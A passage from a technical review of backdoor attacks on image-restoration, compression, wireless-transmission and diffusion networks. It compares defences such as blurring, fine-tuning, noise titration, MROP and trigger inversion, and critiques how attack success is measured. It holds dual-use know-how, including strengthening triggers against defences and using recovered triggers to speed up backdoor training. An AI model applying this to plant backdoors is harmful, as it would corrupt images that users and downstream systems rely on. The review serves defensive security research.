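The width of the blur is σ, in pixels. At σ = 0.3 each pixel keeps about 98% of its own value, so the image hardly changes and the trigger remains. At σ = 0.6 each pixel keeps about 44% and takes the rest from its neighbours. This blur removes the LIRA trigger's effect almost completely and lowers the quality of clean images by about 2.2 dB. It removes only part of the frequency trigger's effect, leaving the picture 8 dB worse than a clean one with the same blur, which means about six times the squared error.

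Reducing the number of colour levels is a worse trade-off. With 3 bits per colour (eight levels), the triggered picture is still badly damaged and clean images lose almost 9 dB.

The attacker can respond by strengthening the trigger. When Yu and colleagues tripled the strength of theirs, the triggered picture's PSNR fell back to 4.08 dB after the σ = 0.6 blur and to 4.98 dB after the reduction to 3 bits. The stronger trigger is easier to see, as the limit on its typical change rises from 1.3 to 3.8 on the 0 to 255 scale and the PSNR between clean and triggered inputs can fall from about 46 to 36.5 dB. Tripling the strength of the LIRA trigger did not help it survive the blur, and the picture stayed at 30.33 dB.

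Jiang and colleagues ran similar tests on I2I Backdoor, their attack that makes restoration networks return a picture of a bug. The output still matched the bug closely as they reduced the number of colour levels. When they compressed the inputs, the network's normal results worsened faster than the match did. Their trigger is much stronger than the codec trigger, which probably helps it survive.

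Heavy input processing also does more harm with models that output images than with classifiers. A classifier can still recognise a slightly blurred stop sign, but blurring removes the fine detail that users of a restoration network want.

### Retraining on clean images

Jiang and colleagues next tested a defender who fine-tunes the backdoored denoiser on clean images amounting to 10% of the original training set. After 50 epochs, the SSIM between the triggered output and the bug was between 0.9980 and 0.9994 on all five networks. Normal denoising also hardly changed.

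BADSEG's segmentation backdoor was much less resistant to fine-tuning on the same share of clean data. A likely reason is that the backdoored denoiser already performs well on clean images, so training on more of them barely changes its weights. The result may also depend on how aggressively the defender trains, as it did with Kurita and colleagues' text backdoors, but Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison.

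When the attack targets a classifier that receives the denoised image, the user can retrain the classifier instead. Jiang and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered to mislead it. They computed each alteration in ten steps and let it change a pixel by at most 4/255. This partially protected classifiers, and ordinary mistakes could account for much of the remaining attack success rate. Adversarial training helped object detectors less and lowered their mean average precision by about 3.1 points. The researchers suggest that patterns designed to mislead detectors transfer more easily between models.

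This defence also leaves the backdoor in the denoiser. It can't help a person who looks at the denoised picture, or a company that supplies images to somebody else's classifier.

### STRIP rebuilt with image similarity

Jiang and colleagues adapted STRIP by replacing the entropy of the labels with the LPIPS distance between output images. The defender blends the suspect image with each of 400 clean images, runs the blends through the network, and measures the distance from each output to the output for the unblended suspect image. If the backdoor stays active in the blends, every output should show the bug and the distances should be small. A clean image should give varied outputs and larger distances.

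The two sets of distances were almost the same. Jiang and colleagues explain that blending destroys the trigger, a faint universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) spread over the whole image. An equal blend, for example, would halve the trigger's strength and cover it with details from another photograph. The backdoor then stays inactive, and the network processes the blend like any ordinary input.

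The test covered only this trigger on one denoiser, DPIR. A bold patch might survive blending and be detected, but the method would still work only for attacks that return the same picture each time. A denoiser that adds a faint misleading pattern to each photograph would produce different outputs for different blends, with or without the trigger.

### Noise titration

The channel-triggered attack needs a different kind of test because its trigger is the state of the radio link and the images are clean. Wan and colleagues, who designed the attack, also proposed a way to detect it. They feed the decoder only random noise and gradually increase the noise's strength. A decoder without the backdoor outputs a shapeless image, while a backdoored one produces a clear copy of the attacker's picture once the noise is strong enough.

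To automate the comparison, they pass each output to an ordinary image classifier and record the probability of its most likely label. The score for noise of strength r is

π(r) = (number of outputs with top probability above χ) / (number of noise samples)

The confidence threshold χ is 0.8, so if the classifier labelled the outputs from 950 of 1,000 noise samples with more than 80% confidence, the score would be 0.95. As the noise gets stronger, the backdoored decoder's score approaches 1 sooner than the clean decoder's. The defender doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, because the backdoor responds to a range of noise powers around the one used in training.

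Wan and colleagues present curves comparing clean and backdoored decoders as evidence, but they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate over a larger collection of models. The score also relies on a classifier confidently recognising the attacker's picture, which is less likely if the picture shows something outside the classifier's labels. Checking whether the outputs resemble one another would not require the classifier to recognise the picture.

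Another of their experiments suggests that titration could miss backdoors that respond to the channel's gain instead of its noise. In channels that only added noise, a backdoor that apparently responded to gain had an ASR below 10% at every noise level tested. The researchers also say that titration does not remove the backdoor, and that an attacker who knows about the test could train the decoder to pass it.

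### MROP: find the patch and fill it in

Some defences remove the trigger from the input and leave the network unchanged. For classifiers, TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), looks for the trigger by dividing the image into regions, painting over them one at a time and flagging those that change the predicted label. Defenders need a different signal for networks that output images, because covering any region changes the output.

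*MROP* (mask-region optimized purification; Yang, Noh and colleagues, 2026) defends joint source-channel coding, in which the received image should look like the one sent. In a two-way radio system, every device has both an encoder and a decoder, so the sender can simulate what the receiver will see before transmitting. If the simulated output differs from the input by more than a set threshold, the sender treats the image as triggered. MROP needs only one triggered image, whereas an earlier defence for such systems needed a pair.

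MROP then looks for the trigger. Let f be the whole system, including a simulated channel, and let m be a mask that is 1 on pixels to black out and 0 elsewhere. The defender solves

minimise the average of ‖f((1 − m) ⊙ x) − (1 − m) ⊙ x‖² + λ‖m‖₀

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and the average is over the channel noise. If the mask misses the trigger, the system returns the attacker's picture and the first term is large. If it covers the trigger, the system returns the rest of the image with a black hole in it, and the first term is small. The system might also reproduce a completely black image well, so the second term, which counts the masked values, keeps the mask small.

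An image with 3,072 values has 2³⁰⁷² possible masks, too many to try. Yang and colleagues therefore use a technique like BADSEG's and let each mask value vary smoothly between 0 and 1 during the search:

mᵢ = sigmoid((ℓᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, ℓᵢ is the quantity the defender adjusts, gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a temperature. If ℓᵢ + gᵢ is 1, the mask value is 0.53 at τ = 8 and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.1. Lowering τ from 8 to 0.1 over 100 steps gradually moves the mask values from near 0.5 towards 0 or 1.

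The last stage fills the hole. The defender keeps the mask fixed and adjusts only the pixels inside it, for 150 steps, to minimise

the average of ‖(f(x′) − x) ⊙ (1 − m)‖² + μ·TV(x′)

where x′ is the filled-in image. The first term requires the system to reproduce everything outside the hole. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours a smooth filling. The sender then transmits x′. The patch overwrote the original pixels, so the filling is a plausible guess at what was there.

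For comparison, Yang and colleagues adapted a classification method that blacks out the 5%, 15% or 25% of pixels to which the output is most sensitive. They poisoned 20% of the training data and tested two systems on small photographs. The table shows the adapted method at whichever setting gave the lowest ASR. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, then the PSNR in decibels between the output and the original image, measured outside the trigger. An attack counts as successful if the output is closer to the attacker's picture than to the original.

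| System, image size and patch | No defence | Sensitive pixels removed | MROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJSCC, 32 × 32, 4 × 4 in centre | 99.99 / 9.7 | 52.8 / 14.7 | 0.0 / 28.4 |
| DeepJSCC, 32 × 32, 4 × 4 at random position | 99.99 / 9.7 | 96.5 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 24.7 |
| SwinJSCC, 32 × 32, 8 × 8 in centre | 99.99 / 9.2 | 81.9 / 11.4 | 0.0 / 29.0 |
| SwinJSCC, 96 × 96, 12 × 12 in centre | 99.99 / 9.6 | 0.4 / 19.5 | 0.8 / 24.3 |

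MROP stops the attack almost completely in all four tests. On DeepJSCC, the attack success rate stayed below 2% for centre patches from 4 to 12 pixels wide. MROP's advantage is smaller on the larger images, where the simpler method also stops the attack and MROP mainly produces better images. Its gain over the simpler method there is 4.8 dB, so the paper's concluding claim of more than 10 dB does not hold for every test.

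Yang and colleagues are independent of the people who designed the patch attacks, but they trained the backdoored systems themselves and chose the comparison. They measured every PSNR on triggered images. They do not report how often the detector flags a clean image or misses a triggered one, or what happens to a clean image once it is flagged. A clean image with a lot of fine texture might exceed the threshold just because the system reproduces it badly.

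MROP also relies on the trigger being a compact patch. A frequency trigger or a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) covers the whole image, so a mask that removed it would remove the picture too. The channel-triggered attack leaves the input clean, so a simulation under normal channel conditions would not detect it. A backdoor that only misleads a downstream classifier would probably pass the first check, because the model's output still looks like the input.

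The check could also be useful outside radio systems. Someone who compresses a photograph with a learned codec could decode the file and compare the result with the original before deleting it. This would reveal the attack that ruins the picture, and checking the file size would reveal the attack that inflates it. The comparison could also work for denoising, because a denoised photograph normally differs from its noisy input by far less than a picture of a bug does.

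### Recovering the trigger without knowing the target

Diffusion models also have too many possible outputs for Neural Cleanse. Many backdoors in these models use a trigger pattern δ that, when added to the starting noise, makes the model generate the attacker's picture. Researchers have still found ways to recover δ, a task called trigger inversion, without knowing that picture.

The methods exploit how the attacker trains the model. Ordinary training images become a little noisier at each step t, and the model learns to reverse the process. In an attack called BadDiffusion, the poisoned images also take on a little of the trigger:

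x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) · δ + noise

where α_t is slightly below 1. To reverse this step, the model has to subtract (1 − √α_t)/√α_t times the trigger. A normal denoising step subtracts the network's output, ε_θ, multiplied by (1 − α_t)/(√α_t · √(1 − ᾱ_t)), where ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to t. Setting the two amounts equal gives

ε_θ ≈ λ_t · δ, with λ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t)

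The attacker's picture does not appear in this formula, so the defender can start from a random δ and adjust it until the network's output is close to λ_t · δ. At the start of denoising, ᾱ_t is near 0 and α_t is near 1, so λ_t is about 1/2. An earlier method, Elijah, used 0.5 as a rule of thumb and used only the first step. PureDiffusion, by Truong and Le, calculates λ_t for each step and uses the first 50 steps.

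The defender then refines the result by comparing the model's predictions from two different starting noises. With the trigger present, the model moves towards the same picture whatever the starting noise, so the two predictions should agree once the defender subtracts the part due to the noise. Another earlier method, TERD, also compares two starting noises.

PureDiffusion flags a model as backdoored if the recovered trigger either makes the generated images at least five times as similar as usual or differs too much from ordinary random noise. The similarity test alone found 52.5% of the backdoored models when the attacker used three different target images. The noise test alone found 23.7% when the trigger imitated random noise. Using both tests raised detection to at least 97% in both cases.

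Truong and Le compared the three methods on 200 backdoored and 100 clean models, mostly trained on 32 × 32 photographs. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected. The default triggers came from the original attacks, and Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers, such as a large stop sign.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
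| BadDiffusion | Default | 89.1 | 96.2 | 100 |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25.0 | 11.7 | 92.6 |
| TrojDiff | Default | 43.2 | 92.5 | 100 |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 15.9 | 65.5 | 98.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 11.5 | 88.9 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8.2 | 5.8 | 76.2 |

PureDiffusion raised false alarms in only one of the six settings, on 4.3% of clean models, while Elijah flagged between 13% and 53% of clean models. Truong and Le used other researchers' published attack code, but they selected the triggers on which the rival methods scored low. An independent team would have to confirm the size of PureDiffusion's advantage.

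The method can also help attackers. In nearly half the test scenarios, the recovered trigger activated the backdoor more reliably than the original one. An attacker could therefore train the backdoor briefly and then optimise the trigger. In one experiment, the optimised trigger reached an attack success rate of 100% after 20 epochs of backdoor training, while the original reached about 90% after 100 epochs.

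Only part of this approach would transfer to an ordinary denoiser or super-resolution network. Such a network produces its output in a single pass, so there is no series of steps from which to calculate λ_t. The consistency test is more promising. A defender could look for a faint pattern t that makes the outputs for two unrelated photographs nearly the same:

minimise the average of ‖F(x₁ + t) − F(x₂ + t)‖², subject to a limit on the size of t

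A defender could search for a pattern of limited size that makes a network return similar outputs when added to two different photographs. This search needs no list of targets and suits attacks such as I2I Backdoor, which returns the same bug for every triggered photograph. The size limit is essential because a strong enough pattern would hide both photographs and make the outputs alike even on a clean network. The search would miss attacks whose output depends on the input, such as one that returns a blurred version of each face.

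It is unclear whether anyone has tried this on a restoration network. Truong and Le worked only on diffusion models, and Jiang and colleagues said Neural Cleanse was not directly applicable to their attack and did not try to adapt it.

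## Why low-level vision was studied late, and what an image output changes

When Yu and colleagues presented their backdoor for image codecs in 2023, they wrote that such attacks had been "largely neglected" in low-level vision. They cited backdoors in text, segmentation and point-cloud models and added that "fewer efforts" had gone into low-level tasks. Judging by their titles, two of the three papers cited after that remark are about removing shadows from photographs, and the third is about brightening dark ones. They are probably meant as examples of low-level tasks, which leaves the claim without evidence.

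The comparison also rests on only four papers from the other domains. Yu and colleagues cite one on text, one on segmentation and two on point clouds. At least two earlier papers, by Salem and colleagues in 2020 and Taneja and colleagues in 2022, had already studied backdoors in networks that take in an image and return one, but the codec paper cites neither.

### Competing claims to be first

Yu and colleagues claimed only to be the first to attack learned image compression. The earlier work from 2020 does not contradict this, because its autoencoders were not designed to produce small files.

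Jiang and colleagues made the broader claim in 2024 that theirs was the first backdoor attack on image-to-image networks. But earlier attacks had targeted autoencoders in 2020, reconstruction networks in 2022, codecs in 2023 and face-restoration models in early 2024, all of which take in an image and return one. Jiang and colleagues cite Salem and colleagues only for their attack on GANs, which they set aside because image-to-image networks have no generator or discriminator. That reason is weak, because an autoencoder has no discriminator either, and ESRGAN, one of the five networks Jiang and colleagues attacked, uses GAN training to sharpen its output. Their claim is easier to defend if it covers only denoising and ordinary super-resolution.

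Taneja and colleagues also described their study as the first on poisoning the training of reconstruction networks. They published it at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, which may be why vision and security researchers overlooked it.

### A rough count of papers

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on vision models and sorts them by task. In the table, the rows marked "survey" count the attack papers it cites under each task, by the publication year it lists. Its section on tasks has no heading for compression, denoising or super-resolution. The rows marked "by hand" count attack papers found through searches and citations, excluding those on GANs and diffusion models.

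| Task | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, survey | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Object detection, survey | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Segmentation, survey | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Segmentation, by hand | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image to image, by hand | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The counts are small and depend on which papers the surveyors chose to cite and the searches found. The survey rows also understate work on classifiers, which fills most of the survey's other sections. Even so, low-level vision was clearly far behind classification when Yu and colleagues wrote. It was not clearly behind segmentation, which it had overtaken in the hand count by 2025.

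### Possible reasons for the delay

None of these papers investigates why the work came late. Several document an obstacle, but any claim that the obstacle delayed the work is an inference.

The best-documented obstacle applies to codecs, because a codec's input is also its training target. If an attacker adds a triggered image T(x) to the training set, the codec learns from the pair (T(x), T(x)) and does best by reproducing T(x). The attacker has no separate label to falsify, so the poisoned example just teaches normal compression. Yu and colleagues modified the encoder for this reason. The obstacle is a good reason not to attack a codec through its data, but it does not explain why nobody modified one sooner. Salem and colleagues had already planted backdoors in autoencoders, which have the same kind of target, by controlling the training.

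In denoising and super-resolution, the target is a separate file that the attacker can replace, but anyone who inspects the data can see the replacement. Guo and colleagues describe this as the weakness of earlier super-resolution attacks. Wrong class labels are visible too, and they did not hold back research on classifiers, but one more image labeled "7" does not stand out among thousands of clean ones. A clean restoration target normally belongs to one input, so a simple search for duplicates could find the photograph that the poisoned BadRefSR pairs share. This matters only to an attacker who publishes the training data, because one who delivers a finished network never has to show the false targets.

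Jiang and colleagues argue that linking a trigger to a target picture is much more complicated than linking it to a class. Their denoising results offer little support for this, because most of the triggers they tried produced the target picture almost perfectly. A single fixed picture serves the attacker much as a class does. But Taneja and colleagues found that simple triggers performed poorly on reconstruction networks, so the difficulty may depend on the task. The idea that research was delayed because image outputs have no classes is an inference.

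Jiang and colleagues also show that triggers borrowed from classifiers can damage a network's normal output, though the problem is less general than they suggest. They tried four ways of balancing normal training against backdoor training, and the damage often depended on which one they used. With a colour shift as the trigger, the denoiser DPIR had a clean SSIM of 0.795 with PCGrad and 0.887 with fixed weights, compared with 0.894 without a backdoor. The reflection trigger worked on all five denoisers, since for each one at least one balancing method gave a match to the target above 0.98 and lowered clean SSIM by no more than about 0.03. That trigger is a faint copy of the target picture, which may have made the target easier to produce.

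Guo and colleagues found the opposite ranking in super-resolution. A plain patch lowered clean PSNR by 0.38 to 0.47 dB across five networks and three test sets. The universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which Jiang and colleagues had recommended for preserving normal output, lowered it by 0.47 to 1.39 dB. The two teams used different training targets, so neither result settles which trigger is better. An early researcher might have found a patch discouraging on a denoiser but promising on a super-resolution network.

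Another documented obstacle is that some frequency triggers do not suit images of different sizes. These triggers alter the transform of the whole image, so their scale depends on its width. A wave that repeats eight times has a wavelength of 4 pixels across an image 32 pixels wide, but 96 pixels across one 768 pixels wide. A network that examines small neighbourhoods would probably not recognise the two as the same pattern. Yu and colleagues name two attacks with this limitation, from 2021 and 2022. The limitation cannot explain the delay before those attacks existed, and FTrojan, also from 2021, avoids it by working on small blocks.

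Abbasi and colleagues attribute the focus on classification partly to standard datasets such as CIFAR and ImageNet, which make results easy to evaluate and reproduce. They add that researchers developed many defences, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures, mainly on classification benchmarks, and that new attacks then exposed gaps in those defences. Each result gave other researchers something to improve on. Low-level vision had standard test images, such as Kodak and Set14, but no agreed measure of attack success and few defences to beat. This plausibly slowed research, but that is again an inference.

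The attacker's gain may also be less direct. A spammer profits as soon as a filter labels a message "not spam", but a user who gets a picture of a bug from a denoiser will probably just use another program. Many restoration attacks benefit the attacker only when another model acts on the output, and attacking that model directly might be easier. This explanation is entirely inferred, and it has exceptions. Inflated files cost money regardless of image quality, and a false detail in a medical scan could mislead a doctor.

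### Image generators as a counterexample

GANs and diffusion models also output images and have no target class or obvious threshold for success, but researchers attacked them fairly early. Salem and colleagues planted backdoors in GANs in 2020. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn reported in *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) that attacking even large models such as StyleGAN took only modest computing effort. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues cited three backdoor papers on GANs and three on diffusion models. In 2025, Truong and Le cited seven attacks on diffusion models, four of them aimed at the text prompt.

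The delay is easier to compare if we count from the year each kind of network appeared. Modern diffusion models date from 2020, and backdoor attacks on them appeared within about three years. Such attacks took six years to appear for GANs (2014), seven for learned codecs (about 2016), and about ten for neural super-resolution (2014). The starting dates are debatable, but diffusion models clearly attracted attention faster.

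An image output therefore cannot explain the delay by itself. Neither can the lack of a target class or the unsuitability of label-based defences, since both also apply to generators. Research on adversarial examples supports this conclusion, because it had already given researchers ways to measure damage to an output image. Jiang and colleagues cite four papers on attacks against unmodified image-to-image networks, including those for denoising, super-resolution and colouring. Four of the codec paper's authors had also studied attacks on rain removal in 2022.

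Unlike the generators in these early attacks, which start from random numbers, a restoration network receives a picture and has to keep most of it while removing the rest. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that the network will neither treat as ordinary detail nor remove as noise. This may be part of why simple triggers failed on reconstruction networks, although a visible square worked on autoencoders.

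The other difference is in how people obtain the models and in the harm an output image can do directly. AI4Europe's *The Devil is in the GAN*, a page offering code for attacks on generators, explains that training large generators takes expertise, a lot of data and extensive computing, so many companies can be expected to get them from others. Truong and Le describe a start-up that downloads a backdoored diffusion model and unknowingly shows paying customers harmful or copyright-infringing images.

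Denoisers can take much less compute to train than codecs. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, one pass through the training data took between 9 and 93 seconds on a single graphics card, so a user who distrusted a downloaded denoiser could often train a replacement. Yu and colleagues trained their codecs for at least 100 passes through about 154,000 images, with a separate model for each quality level.

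Low-level vision was most likely studied late because researchers concentrated on widely downloaded models whose output is directly valuable to an attacker, though this is an inference. Attacking low-level vision had a less obvious benefit, and triggers for some tasks were harder to design. Codecs have no separate label, which explains why the first attack on them modified the model, but not why it came in 2023.

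### Targets on a sliding scale

A classifier with ten labels can give nine wrong answers. An attacker who targets a restoration network can choose any picture between the correct one, y, and an unrelated one, b. One simple way to write this choice is

y_s = (1 − s)·y + s·b

where s runs from 0 to 1. At s = 0 the output is correct, and at s = 1 it is the attacker's picture. The squared error grows with s², so halving s raises the PSNR by about 6 dB. The attacker can thus trade the strength of the effect for a lower risk that someone notices.

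Guo and colleagues tested a similar trade-off by varying how far a false training target could differ from the original. Loosening the limit made the target's squared error about eight times as large but barely raised the attack success rate (ASR), so the attacker gained little from making the change more obvious.

The attacker can also choose targets that do not lie on the line between y and b, such as a blurred picture, an intact picture with an inflated file size, or a picture with an added pattern that only a downstream model responds to. Jiang and colleagues say their method could also make a network return noisy or low-resolution images. They consider returning an unrelated picture harder and more serious, although a poor restoration is less likely to reveal the attack.

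### The same outputs under four thresholds

Abbasi and colleagues extend the attack success rate (ASR) beyond classification by counting the triggered inputs on which the intended misbehaviour occurs. When the output is an image, this requires choosing a threshold for how wrong the image must be to count.

Yu and colleagues' tests of input processing show how much this decision matters. They ran their attack on picture quality under eight conditions, one without processing and seven with some blur or fewer colour levels. With the frequency trigger, the average output PSNR was between 3.46 and 5.65 dB in five conditions, and 10.34, 12.86 and 20.76 dB in the other three. With the LIRA trigger, it was between 6.31 and 8.14 dB in five, and 16.50, 28.68 and 29.38 dB in the other three.

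They did not set a threshold for success. The table applies four possible thresholds, treating each condition as one trial. The last column applies the same threshold to clean images, which should never count as successes.

| An attack succeeds if the PSNR is | Frequency trigger | LIRA trigger | Clean images counted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 dB | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Below 10 dB | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
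| Below 25 dB | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| At least 5 dB lower than for a clean image with the same processing | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The LIRA trigger never works at a threshold of 6 dB, but it ties with the frequency trigger at 10 dB. At 25 dB, the frequency trigger succeeds every time, even after a strong blur that leaves the picture recognisable. However, a clean image also counts as a success at that threshold, because the largest reduction in colour levels lowers its PSNR to about 22 dB. Comparing each triggered image with a clean one processed the same way avoids this error, although requiring a 5 dB gap is still arbitrary.

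Researchers can instead measure success with a trained classifier, but its errors affect the result. The classifier that Guo and colleagues used to recognise traces of the attacker's picture was 92.4% accurate on its own test images, yet they report an ASR of 0.00% for clean networks in all fifteen tests. If half of the classifier's test images contained the target and it produced no false positives, it must have missed about 15% of the targets, which is hard to reconcile with an ASR as high as 90%. The classifier may have performed differently on the images used to measure ASR, or Guo and colleagues may have assumed the zeros without measuring them.

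### Visible and hidden harm

An attacker who wants to ruin a picture tries to lower its PSNR, while one who wants to mislead a downstream model tries to keep the PSNR high. A small change in the output can therefore be a failure for the first attacker and a success for the second.

The size of a small change is also a poor predictor of the harm it does downstream. The next table gives results from the attack by Yu and colleagues in which a modified codec makes a segmentation network label cars as road. The size of the change is the mean squared error (MSE) between the codec's clean and triggered outputs.

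| Codec quality | LIRA, change in output | LIRA, ASR | Frequency trigger, change in output | Frequency trigger, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 0.000049 | 6.0% | 0.000108 | 76.4% |
| Level 2 | 0.000156 | 79.6% | 0.000114 | 81.0% |

At level 1, the frequency trigger changes the output about twice as much as LIRA and is far more effective. At level 2, LIRA changes the output more but is slightly less effective. All four changes correspond to a PSNR of at least 38 dB, so a person probably wouldn't notice them.

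Measuring damage is also misleading when the image would have been poor without the backdoor. Wan and colleagues, who used the state of a radio channel as a trigger, tested one backdoor at a signal-to-noise ratio of −15 dB, where the noise has about 32 times the power of the signal. Even a clean decoder would probably recover little of the original image under those conditions. Both it and the backdoored decoder would score badly against the original, so a tester has to compare the output with the attacker's target image to detect the backdoor.

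### What "clean-label" can mean

Guo and colleagues point out that existing clean-label attacks depend on classes, which super-resolution does not have. In a digit classifier's training data, many images share the label "7", so the network can learn that a trigger found only on sevens predicts that label.

Suppose an attacker tries this in super-resolution by adding a trigger to the small picture x and leaving the large picture y unchanged. The network then learns

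F(T(x)) = y

which trains it to ignore the trigger. Each target belongs to a different input, so the trigger does not predict anything about the target. The poisoned pairs would just make the network more robust.

BadSR gets around this by requiring only that the target look correct. It allows any false target within a distance ε of the original, so how "clean" a target is depends on ε and on the viewer. A closer counterpart to the attack on classifiers would leave every target unchanged and add the trigger only to pairs whose targets already share a flaw, such as slight blur, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with blur. This design is hypothetical, and a good dataset might contain too few flawed targets for it to work.

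### The domains compared

In *Toward secure AI*, Ahmad, Shah and colleagues reviewed backdoors in text, vision, graph networks and generative AI. They found that fragmented, domain-specific measures make results hard to compare. The table compares the main domains and gives the year of an early attack in each.

| Domain | Typical triggers | Target | Measure of success | Attacker's usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
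| Image classification, 2017 | Patch, faint picture, warp, frequency pattern | One label | Share of triggered images with that label | Training data or weights |
| Text classification, 2019 | Rare word, sentence, syntax, style | One label | Share of triggered texts with that label | Training data or weights |
| Point-cloud classification, 2021 | Added points, rotation, bending | One label | Share of triggered objects with that label | Training data |
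| Segmentation, 2021 | Drawn line, printed picture, object in the scene | False labels for chosen pixels | Share of those pixels with the false label | Training data |
| Text generation, 2020 | Name, word, phrase | Fixed sentence, slant, gibberish, harmful answer | Text search, rating by another model, rise in perplexity | Training data or weights |
| GANs and diffusion models, 2020 | Value or pattern in the starting noise, text prompt | Chosen picture or kind of picture | Similarity to the picture, share of outputs of that kind | Control of training, or training data for prompt triggers |
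| Autoencoders and codecs, 2020 | Coloured square, frequency pattern | Chosen or ruined picture, large file, downstream error | MSE, PSNR, bits per pixel, downstream ASR | Control of training, or encoder weights |
| Wireless image transmission, 2025 | Channel noise or gain, pattern in the image | Chosen picture | Similarity to the picture | Control of training |
| Restoration and super-resolution, 2022 | Faint pattern across the image, altered reference picture | Chosen or blurred picture, downstream error | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, trained classifier, downstream ASR | Control of training, or training data |

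An ASR of 90% therefore means different things in different rows. For a classifier, it means nine in ten triggered inputs got the attacker's label, while for a super-resolution network, it may mean another network detected traces of the attacker's picture in nine in ten outputs.

The attacker's access also affects the comparison. An outsider needed 57 poisoned photographs to attack a face-recognition system trained on 600,000. In many attacks on image-to-image networks, the attacker controls the whole training process, so the high success rates are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.
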